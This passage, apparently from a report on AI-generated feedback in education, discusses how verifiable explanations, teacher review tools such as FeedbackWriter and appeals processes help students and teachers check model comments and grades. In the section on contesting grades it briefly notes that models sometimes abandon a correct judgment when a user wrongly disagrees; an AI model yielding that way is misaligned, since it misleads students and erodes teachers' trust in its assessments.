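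Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the AI's answer. In one of their examples, a person has to decide whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit, and an AI recommends "yes". Given only that answer, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking the path is much quicker than solving the maze, so even a fairly inaccurate AI is useful.

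They support the argument with published experiments covering 29 tasks, sorted by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Success meant that the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Did the explanation allow checking? | Tasks | Person and AI together did better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | In all 5 |
| No | 24 | In 3, but they also did so without the explanation |

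The split is clean, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were public, and whether an explanation allows checking is partly a matter of opinion. For example, they classed written reasons for answers about long documents as uncheckable in one experiment and as checkable in another, where the explanation was interactive.

The argument fits feedback well. Imagine that Nadia gets these two comments, both of them unfair:

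> You never mention anyone who disagrees with you.

> Your treatment of opposing views lacks depth.

She can refute the first comment in seconds by pointing to "Some people say a later start is bad for parents". She has no way to check the second against her paragraph, because she doesn't know what would count as depth, so she can only trust the program or ignore the comment. Being specific also makes a correct comment easier to check. To check "After 'They are wrong', you give no reason", she only has to read one short part of her text.

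A quotation alone is not enough to show someone whether the feedback is right. Fok and Weld contrast two explanations. One highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia to support the claim that Einstein was born in Ulm, and that sentence settles the matter. The other highlights the enthusiastic opening of a film review to support the claim that the review is positive. It looks just as convincing, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. Similarly, the false 4 for Nadia's paragraph could come with an accurate quotation of "They are wrong". She would need to see the rubric line beside it, and perhaps a pair of examples, one with a rejected objection and one with an answered objection.

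Verification always takes some knowledge. Fok and Weld borrow a condition from research on group decisions: a person who can't solve a problem must still be able to recognise a solution when someone presents it. Recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, and a well-made comment can help a beginner do it. But some questions, such as whether a poem is moving, have no demonstrably correct answer, and no explanation will make verdicts on them easy to check.

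If a path drawn through the maze crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another path may exist. Likewise, a comment that misquotes Nadia may accompany a correct score, so she should distrust the comment without assuming that she deserved a better score. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them would hardly help, because the person would need to compare all three. Similarly, Nadia can't check the claim "Opposing views are the weakest part of your essay" without seeing the verdicts on the other parts. Fok and Weld predict that explanations will be of little help with such comparisons, but they did not test this.

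For a single decision, they consider faithfulness less important than verifiability, since an unfaithful explanation can still let someone confirm the answer.

### When a wrong comment still helps

Mahajani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Okoso and colleagues for the more hopeful view that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer can still spark new ideas or prompt people to reflect. This is plausible for writing. If a comment wrongly claimed that level 4 requires Nadia to discuss after-school sport, she might realise that sport raises an objection she had not considered, and answer it.

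The usual definition of appropriate reliance leaves out this benefit because it covers only whether she accepts the comment. But the benefit depends on her thinking about the comment. Many students in Tao and colleagues' experiment adopted flawed suggestions and gave reasons of two or three words, which show little reflection. To show that wrong comments help on balance, a study would have to count the worse revisions along with the new ideas.

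### A teacher between the model and the student

Schools often rely on a teacher to catch what students can't. How much teachers change depends heavily on what they are asked to review.

| Study | What the reviewers checked | Left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Borchers and colleagues | Comments on short answers | 77.8% |
| *PyEvalAI* | Scores and comments on programming exercises | 57.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | Judgements of whether an essay met a rubric item | 88.7% |

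In the data that Borchers and colleagues analysed, teachers marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the model wrote its comment. The comment explained the teacher's verdict, so the high acceptance rate is not evidence that the model would have marked the answers correctly itself. The tenth of teachers who edited most often changed about two thirds or more of the comments they saw. Teachers saw only 11.5 comments each on average, so some who never edited may have had little to correct.

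When teachers did edit the feedback, they mostly shortened it. Edited comments went from about 48 words to 41, and the share that offered explanations or strategies, beyond saying what was right or wrong, fell from 60% to 48%. Teachers may therefore remove some of the explanations a developer adds. They may have good reasons, since advice can be hard to find in a long comment, but the student would also use the explanation to check the verdict.

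The tutors in *PyEvalAI* (2025) checked both the score and the text of the feedback for 277 solutions. They changed both in 25.6% of cases, only the score in 8.7% and only the text in 7.9%. They were correcting everything to measure the system's accuracy, so they were probably more thorough than a busy teacher would be.

FeedbackWriter, the tool used in the trial in which Lu and colleagues found better student revisions, is designed to make the model's errors easy to see. For each rubric item, GPT-4o highlights the sentences it considers relevant, judges whether they meet the item, and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant can move the highlight, reverse the judgement with a click, and use or rewrite the draft. The box for the final comment starts empty, so the student receives only what the teaching assistant puts there.

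In the early 2025 trial, eleven assistants reversed 11.3% of the model's judgements, or nearly three per essay. They used its drafts for about half of their comments. They almost never moved a highlight, because they used highlights only to find the evidence. On first drafts, reversals fell from 4.7 per essay in the first assignment to 0.7 in the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics, although a different group of assistants was using the tool by then.

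In an earlier study by the same group, *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays* (2025), Lu, Mahesh and colleagues watched five assistants compare GPT-4o's comments with their own over 20 sessions in autumn 2024. The model misjudged technical terms that the rubric didn't define, such as "demand" as opposed to "quantity demanded". It also rejected correct answers that used unexpected wording. For example, it might not accept "the demand curve shifts to the left" as a description of a fall in demand. The assistants found such errors easy to correct because the highlight showed them which sentence the model had misjudged, but one worried about overlooking sentences that weren't highlighted.

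Almost all of them wanted to read the essay and reach their own judgement before looking at the model's. The assistants in the later trial reported doing so, but the tool didn't enforce it. Their scores also varied less from one assistant to another than those of colleagues without AI suggestions. They may have followed the rubric more closely, or the suggestions may have drawn them all towards the model's scores. An expert who marked 60 of the essays by hand agreed with the model on 84.6% of items, slightly less often than the assistants did. The samples differ, so this is only weak evidence that the assistants leaned towards the model. Hiding the model's judgement until the assistant has entered their own could test this.

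These assistants had all earned top grades in the course and had trained in giving feedback. The highlights helped them because they already knew the economics. Checking the model's feedback also saved them no time compared with writing feedback unaided.

Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, propose giving instructors and students different views of the same result. The instructor would see the evidence for each criterion, the model's confidence, possible alternative scores and warnings about inconsistent marking. The student would see a shorter, constructive message that doesn't overstate certainty and leaves out the grading deliberations. They have not tested the proposal. The shorter message would spare students a great deal of text, but a student who disputes her mark may need details it omits, such as that the model rated a 4 almost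 as likely as a 3.

### Contesting a comment or a grade

EU rights to an explanation rarely cover comments on a draft, so whether a student can object to a comment depends on the school and the tool. What she needs depends on her objection.

| Objection | What the student needs | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The comment misstates my essay | The passage it refers to | Anyone who reads the passage |
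| The essay does meet the standard | The rubric line and the stated reason | A teacher who knows the rubric |
| My answer is right but differs from the expected one | The expected answer | Someone who knows the subject |
| Something irrelevant affected my score | Records of the grading, and new runs | The school or the developer |

If a comment identifies the passage and the standard, the student can raise the first two objections herself. The third is a real possibility, as the economics essays showed, but if her answer has been rejected, she may conclude that she was wrong. She can't produce the evidence for the fourth.

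A student may also need to know how strictly the model was told to mark. Sapkota and Murshed had six models, including ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mark 28 discrete mathematics exams under a strict instruction and a generous one. The generous instruction brought every model's marks closer to the human marks. Even then, the best models matched the human mark exactly on an average of only 22% of answers. Sapkota and Murshed conclude that instructors should approve the final grades and keep a record for contested scores.

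The objection has to reach a person with the authority to change the result. Replying to the model isn't enough, because models sometimes abandon a correct judgment when a user wrongly disagrees. The person reviewing the objection should reread the work before looking at the program's score, and give reasons for their decision. Comments attached to particular sentences also help. One FeedbackWriter user found that they made it easier to recall the reasons for a grade when a student asked for a regrade.

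An appeals process will still find only the errors that students notice and object to. Assistants in the FeedbackWriter trial preferred a model that was too strict, because it was easier to check a fault the model reported than to find one it had missed. Students are even less likely to find a missed fault, and they have no motive to report it. Nadia won't appeal against a 4 that is too high, so the school has to check a sample of the good marks itself.
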